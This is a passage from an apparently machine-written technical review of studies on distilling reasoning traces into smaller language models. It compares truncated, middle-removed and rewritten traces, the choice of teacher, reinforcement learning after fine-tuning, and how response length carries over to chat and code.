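Chen and colleagues also used short traces. They first dropped every example longer than about 4,000 tokens, which left averages between 1,854 and 2,498 tokens. Half of an example that short may contain a complete solution, while the first half of a 20,000-token trace may contain only failed attempts.

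The result is consistent with the finding that truncation makes students write longer. The visible answer makes up only 11% to 22% of these sequences on average, so the first half rarely includes the end-of-thinking token. But accuracy doesn't measure whether a student stops promptly. A student could find the right answer, continue for thousands of tokens and still receive credit if it finished before the 32,768-token limit, or if the grader accepted an answer from an unfinished trace.

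Losing the visible answer seems to matter little. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave student models the full sequence but computed the loss only on the trace. These models were about as accurate as those trained with the loss on the full sequence, while models trained only on the visible answer were the least accurate. The traces usually already contained everything in the answer.

### When an action follows the cut

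Truncation did more damage in Lù and Reddy's experiment with web agents. Each training example contains a view of a web page, reasoning, and the action the teacher took, such as clicking a button. The reasoning blocks average about 1,000 characters. Lù and Reddy cut them to 500 or 250 characters, or removed them, but kept the action. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on each version and tested the resulting models on 381 WebArena tasks.

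| Reasoning in the training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.5% |
| None | 33.6% |
| First 500 characters | 31.0% |
| First 250 characters | 26.8% |
| No training (original model) | 31.0% |

Cutting the reasoning to 500 characters left the student no better than the original model. Complete reasoning beat both the 500-character and 250-character versions by about three standard errors or more, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. It is less clear whether truncated reasoning is worse than none. The 500-character version completed about ten fewer tasks than the version without reasoning, which is well within sampling error. The 250-character version completed 26 fewer, a difference of about two standard errors.

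Lù and Reddy suggest that students learn to produce reasoning that breaks off in mid-thought. Cutting traces is worse here than in Chen and colleagues' experiment, probably because the web agent's example continues with an action after the break. The student therefore learns to act after an unfinished thought, perhaps before it has worked out what to do. Chen and colleagues' sequences end at the cut. Their students see how a solution begins and can continue it at test time, because no example trains them to answer early.

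The tasks differ too. A mathematical trace often returns to the same result several times, so its second half may repeat much of the first. An agent's reasoning about a single click is short, and the agent may not choose the button until the last sentence.

### Leaving out the middle

Hwang and colleagues divided traces into steps at blank lines and removed the middle steps, so that each example still starts with the problem and finishes with a conclusion. They kept the first and last 100 steps of the s1.1 traces, and the first and last 200 of the OpenThoughts traces. This removed about 20% of all tokens, mostly from long traces, because shorter ones had too few steps to cut. For comparison, they also kept the same number of steps from only the beginning or only the end.

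The table gives the average score on AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH500.

| Student and training data | Full trace | Beginning | End | Both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, s1.1 | 73.5 | 73.7 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, s1.1 | 63.9 | 61.0 | 57.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, OpenThoughts | 65.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, OpenThoughts | 59.0 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 60.0 |

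The beginning of a trace was more useful than the end in all four cases, and Chen and colleagues also found the beginning more useful. Keeping both the beginning and the end scored 1.5 to 5.3 points higher than keeping the beginning alone.

The results give weaker support for Hwang and colleagues' claim that training on traces with the middle removed works better than training on full traces. The gains are 0.6 to 1.7 points, and the largest part of the 32B student's gain comes from AIME 2024. Its scores on that test are consistent with three answers to each of the 30 problems. If so, the student gave four more correct answers out of 90. Each score also comes from a single training run. A safer conclusion is that a curator can cut about a fifth of the text from the middle without a clear loss.

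The location of the cuts matters. When Hwang and colleagues kept the same number of steps but chose them at random, scores were 1.5 to 5.7 points lower than with full traces. Removing one block leaves two continuous pieces of reasoning, while random selection breaks the argument in many places.

Much of the middle is deduction, although they describe it as largely redundant. When three language models classified samples of steps, deduction made up 54% of the removed steps in s1.1 and 39% in OpenThoughts, more than at either end. Backtracking made up 14% and 13%. The middle may contain many attempts that the teacher later abandons, but we can't tell from the labels which deductions the final solution needs.

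Students trained on traces with the middle removed wrote less than students trained on full traces when a problem's usual trace exceeded 15,000 tokens, but more when it was shorter. A student's running costs therefore don't fall in proportion to the fifth of the training text that was removed.

### Rewriting whole traces

A language model can also rewrite a trace so that it is much shorter but still has a beginning, an argument and an end. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) tested this on about 283,000 correct traces from each of two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Two other models, Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-3-14B, rewrote every trace, with instructions to keep the essential steps, key insights and final answer. The rewritten traces averaged between 9% and 21% of the original length, depending on the teacher and the rewriting model.

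Four student models each trained for one pass over each dataset. The table shows their overall accuracy in percent when training updated all their parameters.

| Teacher | Student | Full traces | Rewritten by Llama | Rewritten by Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2 | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| Qwen | Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 66.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6 | 83.4 | 81.7 |
| Qwen | gpt-oss-20B | 81.5 | 76.9 | 75.4 |
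| gpt-oss | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 57.7 | 51.9 | 51.6 |
| gpt-oss | Llama-3.1-8B | 75.4 | 66.9 | 67.1 |
| gpt-oss | Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6 | 83.0 | 81.7 |
| gpt-oss | gpt-oss-20B | 84.4 | 77.6 | 76.7 |

Full traces gave the highest accuracy in every row, and did so again when Griot and colleagues trained three of the students with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. Rewriting the traces lowered accuracy, by 3 to 5 points for the 9B student, but made training 2.0 to 7.6 times as fast and reasoning at test time 3 to 19 times shorter. That trade could make sense for a service with many easy questions and a tight budget.

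Part of the loss may come from less training. The rewritten datasets contain 12% to 30% as many tokens as the originals, and each student saw its dataset once. A curator with a fixed computing budget could use the saved compute for more questions or more passes, but the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy that would recover. However, the 8,192-token limit at test time put students trained on full traces at a disadvantage. They reached the limit in 0.6% to 15.4% of responses, while students of 8 or 9 billion parameters trained on rewritten traces reached it in 1% or less.

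To check whether rewriting does more than save tokens, Griot and colleagues cut each of the Qwen teacher's traces to the length of Ministral's rewrite and kept the final answer. Truncation gave clearly lower accuracy than rewriting for Llama-3.1-8B and for the 0.8B student with LoRA. For the 9B and 20B students, it was competitive with Ministral's rewriting but no better than Llama's. The 9B student wrote a median of 316 reasoning tokens after training on truncated traces, compared with 148 after training on Ministral's rewrites.

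As in the web-agent experiment, these cut traces are followed directly by a result. The larger students may have done better with them because most of the questions were multiple-choice, and about 59% of the training questions came from a single set of medical exams. A strong model can answer many such questions with little reasoning. With LoRA, the 9B student scored 78.1% after training on answers without traces.

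Training loss doesn't reveal this damage. Truncated traces always led to a lower final training loss than Ministral's rewritten ones, even when they produced a less accurate student.

Training on short, complete traces doesn't always teach a small model to stop, either. After full training on Llama's versions of the Qwen traces, the 0.8B student usually wrote short responses but reached the 8,192-token limit on 23.1% of questions. The median length wouldn't reveal these failures, so a curator should also check the share of responses that reach the limit. Length counts should include the visible answer too, since a student may move some of its working there.

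Rewriting did far worse in Hwang and colleagues' comparison. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 to shorten the s1.1 traces to about half their length, ten blocks of text at a time. The 32B student's average fell from 73.5 to 60.1, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 64.4 to 33.3. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the rewriter, the average fell to 49.6.

These rewritten traces kept far more of the original text than those in *Compress-Distill*, so the degree of shortening can't explain the larger loss. Hwang and colleagues suggest that rewriting disrupted the wording and structure of the reasoning. Their method also rewrote each passage separately, so the rewriting model never had the whole argument as input. They used only 1,000 examples, and their benchmarks included competition mathematics, where student models may need the checks and changes of approach that a summary leaves out. The tests in *Compress-Distill*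 consist mostly of school arithmetic, medical exams and general knowledge, so its small losses may not carry over to problems as hard as those in AIME.

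## Does the best rule depend on the student, the teacher and later reinforcement learning?

The best rule depends on all three. When trained on only a few thousand examples, students of up to about 3 billion parameters usually learn more from short traces, and larger students learn more from long ones. The choice of teacher can matter more than any length rule, mostly for reasons other than length. If reinforcement learning comes next, a large set of long traces is a better starting point than short ones.

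### Small students and short traces

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten chat models on correct solutions to the 7,500 training problems in MATH, the dataset from which MATH500 is drawn. QwQ-32B-Preview generated the long solutions, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, generated the short ones. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

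| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 |

Every student of 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short solutions, and every larger student did better with long ones. The exact size at which this changes is uncertain, because the average weights five benchmarks equally and one of them, AIME 2024, has 30 problems that each student answered once. One AIME problem therefore moves the average by 0.67 points, more than the whole gap between short and long solutions for Llama-3.2-3B. Two AIME problems account for 1.3 points of the 3.1-point gap for Qwen2.5-3B.

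The long and short solutions came from different models, so they differed in more than length. In another comparison, both teachers were ordinary chat models, one with 72 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. The 0.5B student still scored lower with the larger teacher's solutions (16.9 against 20.4), as did the 1B Llama student (16.5 against 18.5). Very small students can evidently struggle with a strong teacher even when it doesn't write long reasoning traces. Prior knowledge also matters, since a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics showed a much smaller gap between long and short solutions than the general model of the same size.

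Mixing long and short solutions worked better than using either alone. With one long solution for every four short ones, Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9 and Llama-3.2-3B scored 35.1. But mixing solutions from the 72B and 3B chat teachers did almost as well, with scores of 45.8 and 34.7, so the benefit may come from combining sources rather than from including some long traces. Li and colleagues also found that the one-to-four ratio gave Qwen2.5-3B its best average, so that model's gain is probably slightly inflated.

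### How much data closes the gap?

In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine chat models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 220,000 mathematics problems, each with one long, correct R1 trace. With 8,000 examples, models across the size range did worse than before training. Gemma-3-1B kept about a quarter of its original accuracy, and Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%.

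Larger students recovered with less data. Qwen2.5-14B clearly passed its starting score with 16,000 examples, and Qwen2.5-1.5B slightly passed its own with 32,000. Two of the smallest models had not recovered after 220,000 examples. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma-3-1B scored 15%, down from 24%.

Luo and colleagues argue that a student picks up the style of long reasoning before the skill. After training on 8,000 examples, the share of responses in which the Qwen models rechecked or reconsidered something rose from under 5% to about 75%. To test whether longer responses lead to more mistakes, they used arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on these dropped by 30%, while its average response grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600.

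A simple calculation shows how this could happen. If a model gets each step right with independent probability $p$ and never repairs an error, it gets all $k$ steps right with probability $p^k$. When $p$ is 98%, that probability is 82% for ten steps and 30% for sixty. The calculation is too pessimistic for a competent student, which can repair errors by rechecking, but a student that rechecks badly adds steps without repairing its errors.

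The training settings may have deepened the drop. All the runs used the same learning rate and made between 3,000 and 4,000 updates, but the batch size rose from 8 examples in the smallest runs to 128 in the largest. Each update in the runs with 8,000 examples was therefore based on far fewer examples than in the other runs, which made it noisier. Small sets of long traces don't always do harm. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 15.0% on AIME 2024 before training in the OpenThoughts tests, and about 22% after Hassid and colleagues trained it on 1,000 QwQ-32B traces.

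The case against long traces for small students may weaken with more data, because Li and colleagues used only 7,500 examples, close to the amount at which Luo and colleagues found the worst results. In the *Compress-Distill* experiments, with about 283,000 examples, even a 0.8B student did better with full traces than with shortened ones. However, Luo and colleagues trained no students on short traces, so their recovery points don't show when long traces begin to outperform short ones.

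### The best teacher is not always the strongest

The teacher a curator picks also determines the typical trace length. Guha and colleagues compared three teachers for OpenThoughts: QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. The table gives each teacher's own average on 12 benchmarks and its students' averages on the eight benchmarks the project usually uses.

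| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student, code data | Student, mathematics data |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 64.2 | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.3 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45.2 | 29.0 | 30.6 |

QwQ-32B was the best teacher, although R1 had a higher average score. R1's average was higher largely because of JEEBench, where it scored 92.3 and QwQ-32B scored 69.9. QwQ-32B did slightly better than R1 on AIME 2024 and MATH500, so the best teacher was not really the weaker model at mathematics.

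Phi-4's results are poor partly because it often leaves out the tags that mark a passage as code, and the grader then rejects its answer. The student trained on its code data averaged 0.5 on the code benchmarks. But missing tags don't explain the mathematics scores. Students trained on mathematics data averaged 49.0 with Phi-4 as teacher and 71.6 with QwQ-32B. Phi-4 was also the worst of the 11 teachers for all five students in Yang and colleagues' study with 33 traces per problem.

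QwQ-32B's traces were 23% shorter than R1's on the competition problems Hassid and colleagues used. If the difference was similar on the OpenThoughts questions, the better teacher, QwQ-32B, also produced shorter traces there.

Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, provide stronger evidence that average length doesn't explain such differences. They collected three teachers' responses to the same 1.89 million queries, including ordinary chat, and used only responses that passed automatic checks. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B separately on each teacher's responses. One teacher, AM-Thinking-v1, was the team's own model. The table gives the students' accuracy, with mean output tokens in brackets.

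| Teacher | Mean training tokens | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-v1 | 3,757 | 84.3 (15,274) | 98.4 (3,496) | 65.9 (23,427) |
| Qwen3-235B | 4,197 | 79.4 (13,516) | 93.9 (6,429) | 59.6 (13,577) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3,785 | 70.9 (11,854) | 95.8 (3,613) | 57.0 (30,731) |

Responses from AM-Thinking-v1 and R1 had almost the same average length, but the students trained on them differed by 13.4 points on AIME 2024. Average training length didn't predict output length either, since the R1 student produced the shortest responses on AIME and the longest on LiveCodeBench. The spread of lengths may still matter. AM-Thinking-v1 produced more very short and very long solutions to the mathematics questions than the other teachers, and Tian and colleagues suggest that its student learned from this variety to adapt response length to the problem.

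### DeepSeek-R1 against gpt-oss

*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* compares two teachers with very different reasoning patterns, DeepSeek-R1-0528 (an updated R1) and gpt-oss-120b. It trains four base models on each teacher's traces for about 500,000 mathematics problems that both teachers answered correctly. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

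| Student | R1 traces | gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

The gpt-oss traces are much shorter, averaging 113 steps in a sample of 100 problems, compared with 260 for R1. But the study attributes the difference in accuracy to reasoning style. R1 often proposes one idea after another without working any of them out, while gpt-oss follows a line of deduction further. New proposals made up 33.3% of R1's steps and 22.5% of gpt-oss's, and students picked up their teacher's pattern. Deleting a random tenth of the steps from the training traces also harmed R1's students less than gpt-oss's, which suggests that more of R1's steps were unnecessary.

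Experiments that filtered R1's traces give some support to this explanation. Removing the 20% of traces with the highest share of branching words, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively", raised Qwen3-8B's average score by 2.0 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 1.7. Removing the longest 20% lowered their scores by 2.9 and 5.1 points, respectively. Similarly, when Guha and colleagues removed traces longer than 8,192 tokens from a sample of their final dataset, the student's AIME 2024 score fell from 34.0 to 22.0.

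Both length filters also remove questions, probably hard ones, and Guha and colleagues' filter left fewer training examples. The filtering results therefore don't show that a shorter R1 trace for the same question would be worse. The best branching filter closed about two-fifths of the gap between the teachers for Qwen3-8B and about a third for Qwen2.5-7B, so branching doesn't explain all of it. Style probably explains more of the gap than length does, but no experiment here tested traces with R1's style and gpt-oss's length.

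### The order of the teachers can reverse

*Learning to Reason* (Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues, 2025) found that students reached similar accuracy whichever of the same two teachers they were trained on. The training data covered 242,000 problems that both teachers had answered correctly. R1's responses averaged about 15,500 tokens and gpt-oss's about 3,500. The students were two 12-billion-parameter base models, Mistral-Nemo and Nemotron-Nano. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of eight answers was right, with mean output tokens in brackets.

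| Student and benchmark | R1 traces | gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo, AIME 2025 | 23.3 (29,328) | 30.0 (12,951) |
| Mistral-Nemo, GSM8K | 97.2 (3,883) | 96.4 (609) |
| Mistral-Nemo, MATH500 | 88.0 (14,293) | 88.8 (3,456) |
| Nemotron-Nano, AIME 2025 | 83.3 (20,179) | 83.3 (7,980) |
| Nemotron-Nano, GSM8K | 97.7 (2,010) | 97.0 (375) |
| Nemotron-Nano, MATH500 | 99.0 (5,931) | 98.0 (1,350) |

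The measure hides differences in reliability, because a student that is right once in eight attempts scores the same as one that is always right. The effect on length is clearer. Students trained on gpt-oss traces wrote 56% to 84% fewer tokens, even though Nemotron-Nano had already been trained on R1 traces.

Shmidman and colleagues trained each student on about 11.5 billion tokens. At the average lengths above, that is about 14 passes over the gpt-oss data but only three over the R1 data. The comparison therefore holds training compute equal, but not the number of times a student trains on each solution.

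In Yang and colleagues' experiments, R1 was clearly the better teacher. The next table gives results from the three studies, averaged over students and benchmarks. The scores aren't comparable between rows because the benchmarks and measures differ.

| Study | Problems | R1 traces | gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 5,000 | 47.6 | 38.7 |
| Shmidman and colleagues | 242,000 | 81.4 | 82.3 |
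| *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns* | about 500,000 | 52.0 | 61.0 |

The advantage moves from R1 to gpt-oss as the datasets grow. The choice of students doesn't explain the reversal, since Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B appear in both the first and last studies. One possible reason is that gpt-oss's writing is less familiar to the students, so they need more examples to learn it. In the largest study, the training loss settled at around 0.6 on gpt-oss traces and between 0.2 and 0.3 on R1 traces. But the studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the reversal to dataset size alone, and only an experiment that varied dataset size for both teachers could settle the question.

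### Starting reinforcement learning from long or short traces

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often run it after SFT, as in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, so a student's score right after SFT may matter less than how much it can still improve.

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on correct answers to the MATH training problems, using either long answers from QwQ-32B-Preview or short ones from Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. Accuracy on MATH500 levelled off below 55% with short answers. With long answers, it passed 70% and was still rising at 3.5 billion training tokens. Reinforcement learning then added more than 3 points for the models trained on long answers and almost nothing for those trained on short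 ones.

Length alone did not give the same advantage. Yeo and colleagues also built long traces by prompting models for separate actions, such as decomposing a problem or reflecting on a step, and joining the results. After a student trained on these, reinforcement learning raised its MATH500 score from 48.2% to 52.4% but brought no gain on AIME 2024 or TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems. After training on QwQ's own traces, reinforcement learning raised MATH500 from 54.1% to 59.4% and TheoremQA from 21.8% to 25.2%.

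The amount of long-trace data again matters for small students. Luo and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Models first trained on 8,000 long traces stayed behind those that had skipped SFT, while models first trained on 128,000 improved faster and finished higher. Even the 0.5B model, which SFT had made worse, ended 13% above the version without SFT.

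### Does the length difference survive?

Reinforcement learning can shrink or widen the initial difference in response length, depending on the token limit and the reward. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, which limited responses to 8,192 tokens, students trained on long traces quickly shortened their responses as their accuracy rose, while those that had skipped SFT slightly lengthened theirs. The difference narrowed, but students that started from 8,000 long traces wrote longer responses throughout.

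Yeo and colleagues found the opposite trend with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. Students that started from long traces wrote more and more until they reached the limit, and then their accuracy fell. In both cases, the reward depended only on whether the answer was right.

A limit on response length penalises long responses even when the reward has no length term. If a student finishes a share $f$ of its responses within the limit and gets a share $a$ of those right, its average reward is $fa$. Finishing 60% and getting 80% of those right gives a reward of 0.48, while finishing 95% and getting 70% of those right gives 0.67, so training would favour the shorter responses. When nearly every response already fits, this pressure disappears and the student can gain from reasoning for longer.

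To control length directly, Yeo and colleagues made the reward depend on the response length $L$ relative to the limit $L_{\max}$:

$$R(L) = r_L + \frac{r_0 - r_L}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

The reward moves smoothly from $r_0$ for an empty response to $r_L$ at the length limit, with separate values for right and wrong answers. Right answers earn more when they are short, and wrong answers lose less when they are long, which encourages the student to keep thinking about problems it hasn't solved. This reward kept length and accuracy more stable, and Yeo and colleagues used it in their comparison of long and short starts. With enough training, however, students began to lengthen their responses to hard questions by repeating themselves, so they added a repetition penalty.

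### The token budget at use

A student trained on long traces could score lower than one trained on short traces under a tight token limit, but higher under a loose one. The R1 and gpt-oss comparison partly fits this pattern. Raising the limit from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens lifted the R1-trained Qwen2.5-7B from 49.5 to 54.9, about what the gpt-oss-trained student had scored at 32,000. But the gpt-oss-trained student was still ahead when both had 96,000 tokens.

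Long training traces also helped more under the looser limit. Removing the longest fifth of R1's traces lowered Qwen2.5-7B's AIME 2025 score by 6.8 points at the 32,000-token limit and by 11.5 points at 96,000.

To calculate what a reversal would require, suppose one student's responses average 8,000 tokens and another's 20,000, roughly the AIME 2025 averages for Nemotron-Nano. The logarithms of length follow a bell curve with the same spread as before ($\sigma = 0.75$), and the first student gets 62% of its finished responses right and the second 70%.

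| Token limit | Short-writing student | Long-writing student |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 40% | 14% |
| 32,000 | 61% | 59% |
| 96,000 | 62% | 70% |

The order reverses only because the long-writing student is more accurate when it finishes. The calculation treats finishing and being right as independent, but real students tend to run out of tokens on the hardest problems, which they might have got wrong anyway.

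A student that writes less doesn't always do better under a tight token limit, as Arora and Zanette's results with R1-Distill-7B showed. Under a loose limit, a student with short responses can answer several times and take a vote. On AIME 2025, the gpt-oss-trained Nemotron-Nano could write five answers with the tokens its R1-trained counterpart needed for two.

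## Does trace length carry over into ordinary chat?

Trace length probably carries over into ordinary chat to some extent, but the main comparisons of length rules didn't test this. Models trained on reasoning traces can write more even on problems they find easy. In one experiment, a student model trained only on full traces averaged more than 5,000 tokens when told to answer directly. These results come from mathematics and science questions, so they don't show how much longer chat replies would become, or how much of the increase later chat training would remove.

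### Three kinds of carry-over

SFT on long traces might make a chat model think longer about simple requests. For example, a model that used to take 30 tokens to say how many grams are in a pound might reason for 800 tokens before giving the same answer. The user would wait longer, and someone would pay for the extra tokens.

Alternatively, the visible answer might grow to 300 tokens because the model adds a derivation and a check. This could also happen when the user has switched thinking off, if the model works through the conversion in its visible answer.

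A single figure for response length can't separate changes in the trace from changes in the answer. *Long-Short Chain-of-Thought Mixture Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a study of training on long and short traces together, measures the thinking and the answer as one length. If a method shortened the trace by 500 tokens and lengthened the answer by 500, this measure would show no change.

### What s1, LIMO and OpenThoughts measured

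None of the three projects reports the length of ordinary chat responses. Muennighoff and colleagues tested the s1 models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and Ye and colleagues tested LIMO mainly on mathematics. Guha and colleagues used eight mathematics, code and science benchmarks while designing the OpenThoughts dataset, then four more at the end: AIME 2025, HMMT, newer LiveCodeBench problems and expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

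The final OpenThoughts dataset has 850,000 mathematics examples, 250,000 code examples and 100,000 science examples. It has no separate share of everyday requests to teach the student that a short reply is often enough. However, the student starts from a chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and may keep some of its original behavior. Hassid and colleagues found that S1-short gave shorter outputs than S1-long, but that finding also comes from mathematics and science, so the evidence on chat is indirect.

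### Longer thinking on easy problems

In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked response length on mathematics problems that a model already solved in every attempt. SFT and reinforcement learning, each applied to the same base model, both made responses to these problems longer. Responses to test problems also got longer, so the model hadn't simply memorised long solutions.

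For reinforcement learning, the reward on the easy problems can't explain the increase. The method compares each response with others to the same question. If response $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

When every response to a problem is correct, every reward equals the mean, and training treats all the advantages as zero. An easy problem that the model keeps solving therefore does nothing to lengthen responses, so the change must come from updates on other problems.

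Wu and colleagues suggest that learning to solve hard problems makes words such as "wait" and "however" more likely everywhere, and that each of these words can start another stretch of reasoning. During reinforcement learning, these words became more common on both easy and hard problems, especially the hard ones. This fits their explanation, but the increase could also be a by-product of longer responses. The easy problems were also all mathematics, and a model might respond quite differently to a request for a birthday message.

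SFT can also weaken a setting that is meant to keep thinking short. *$\pi^2$* (2026), a study of reasoning over long documents, fine-tuned models on traces with a median length of 1,480 tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which lets users set its reasoning effort, wrote substantially more afterwards, especially at low effort, probably because the training traces were much longer than its usual low-effort responses. In the same study, the response lengths of a 4-billion-parameter student came to have nearly the same distribution as its teacher's.

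Small models can repeat themselves or fail to stop at all. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared models trained on the s1 questions with either shorter Gemini traces or longer DeepSeek-R1 traces. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces, repetition accounted for more than 60% of wrong responses. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of models from Mistral, says that after ordinary SFT the 3-billion-parameter model was too wordy, repeated itself and sometimes never stopped, even though its training data included short examples and general dialogue. Training it to match a larger model's probabilities for each next token reduced the wordiness.

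### From mathematics to code

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning* that a length habit learned on mathematics also appears on code. They used reinforcement learning to shorten the output of R1-Distill-1.5B. In their basic method, a response earned a reward only if it was correct and no longer than 4,000 tokens. All the training problems were mathematical, yet results on LiveCodeBench changed much as they did on mathematics. For example, the harshest length penalty gave the best code scores under a 2,000-token limit but no clear advantage under looser limits.

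The tendency to write less also carried over between levels of difficulty. A model trained only on easier mathematics problems learned to write less and did about as well on AIME 2025 as one trained on the full set. However, this work doesn't test SFT on selected traces, and its public benchmarks cover only mathematics and code. A reward that depends on length also affects length directly, whereas SFT on short traces affects it only through imitation.

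*Anti-Length Shift* measures this transfer. Its method, DOT, applies only when all 32 sampled responses to a question are correct. It truncates any response more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average and grades what remains. The table shows how response length changed after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. The table also includes DeepScaleR-Preview, an earlier model trained on mathematics without DOT. HumanEval is a benchmark of short programming exercises.

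| Model and training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, DeepScaleR-Preview | −39% | −43% | +6% | −26% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, DOT | −67% | −74% | −35% | −50% |
| R1-Distill-7B, DOT | −63% | −68% | −38% | −38% |

Code responses shortened less than mathematics responses in every row. With DeepScaleR-Preview, HumanEval responses became slightly longer, while responses on the other three benchmarks became much shorter. This exception matters for chat because HumanEval's exercises are probably the closest of these tasks to an everyday request.

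DOT accounts for only part of the shortening. Training the 1.5B model without it still cut AIME responses from 15,498 tokens to 6,879, compared with 5,151 with DOT. The training limit of about 8,000 tokens per response probably explains much of the rest.

### Longer visible answers

DeepSeek measured how accuracy and response length changed when it distilled R1's longer reasoning into DeepSeek-V2.5, a chat model that shows its working in the answer. The baseline version had trained on short worked solutions. On MATH500, distillation raised accuracy from 74.6% to 83.2% and nearly doubled the average response, from 769 tokens to 1,510. On LiveCodeBench, accuracy rose from 31.1% to 37.4%, while length rose only from 718 tokens to 783.

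DeepSeek wanted R1's accuracy without its excessive length, and it chose the distillation settings for the later DeepSeek-V3 to balance the two. The ablation supports the concern about length for mathematics, but it doesn't include chat. Length also increased by very different amounts on the two benchmarks, so the MATH500 figure can't be assumed to hold for chat.

Shortening a trace can move some of the reasoning into the visible answer. In *When Internalization Fails*, Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. When they cut off the model's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens, it wrote more text afterwards, so the total output shrank by less than the amount cut.

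A longer visible answer can offset much of the reduction in trace length. If the trace shrinks by 67%, from 6,000 tokens to 2,000, but the visible answer grows from 400 tokens to 2,400, the total falls by only 31%, from 6,400 to 4,400.

Heddaya and colleagues made these cuts when the student was in use, not in its training data, so their result doesn't show that students trained on short traces write longer answers. They also tested shorter training targets and got the best trade-off between accuracy and length by training on the text that the teacher writes after its reasoning. This text worked better than generic summaries of the same length.

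Training can also teach a model to answer from an unfinished trace. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (Silvestri and Cetin, 2026) has a model generate a full trace and an answer, then trains a copy of the model to give the same answer from the trace cut off at a random point. The loss covers only the answer. With a limit of 128 reasoning tokens, this training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K from 26.3% to 63.5%.

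The trained models also wrote shorter traces when given a larger token budget, even though the loss excluded the trace. Training a model only on answers can therefore change the length of its reasoning. But after training on GSM8K, Qwen3-4B's score on the harder MATH500 problems fell from 91.4% to 86.2% with the full 8,192-token budget.

### Switching thinking off

The clearest evidence on answers given without thinking comes from the mixed distillation experiment in *NaturalThoughts*. Li and colleagues trained students on R1's full traces, on its final answers alone, or on a mixture of the two. Full-trace examples included an instruction to think carefully, and answer-only examples included an instruction to answer directly. Both instructions gave an approximate length in words.

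Li and colleagues then tested each student on GPQA Diamond in three ways. They told it to answer directly, told it to think carefully but let it decide whether to open a trace, or forced it to open one. The table gives average response length in tokens, with accuracy in brackets.

| Training data | Answer directly | Free to choose | Forced to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 321 (34.0%) | 541 (32.4%) | not tested |
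| Full traces only | 5,134 (36.3%) | 7,817 (37.3%) | 8,741 (37.6%) |
| 20% full traces, random | 511 (31.2%) | 1,056 (31.8%) | 8,642 (34.7%) |
| 40% full traces, random | 847 (31.8%) | 1,643 (33.2%) | 9,155 (36.7%) |
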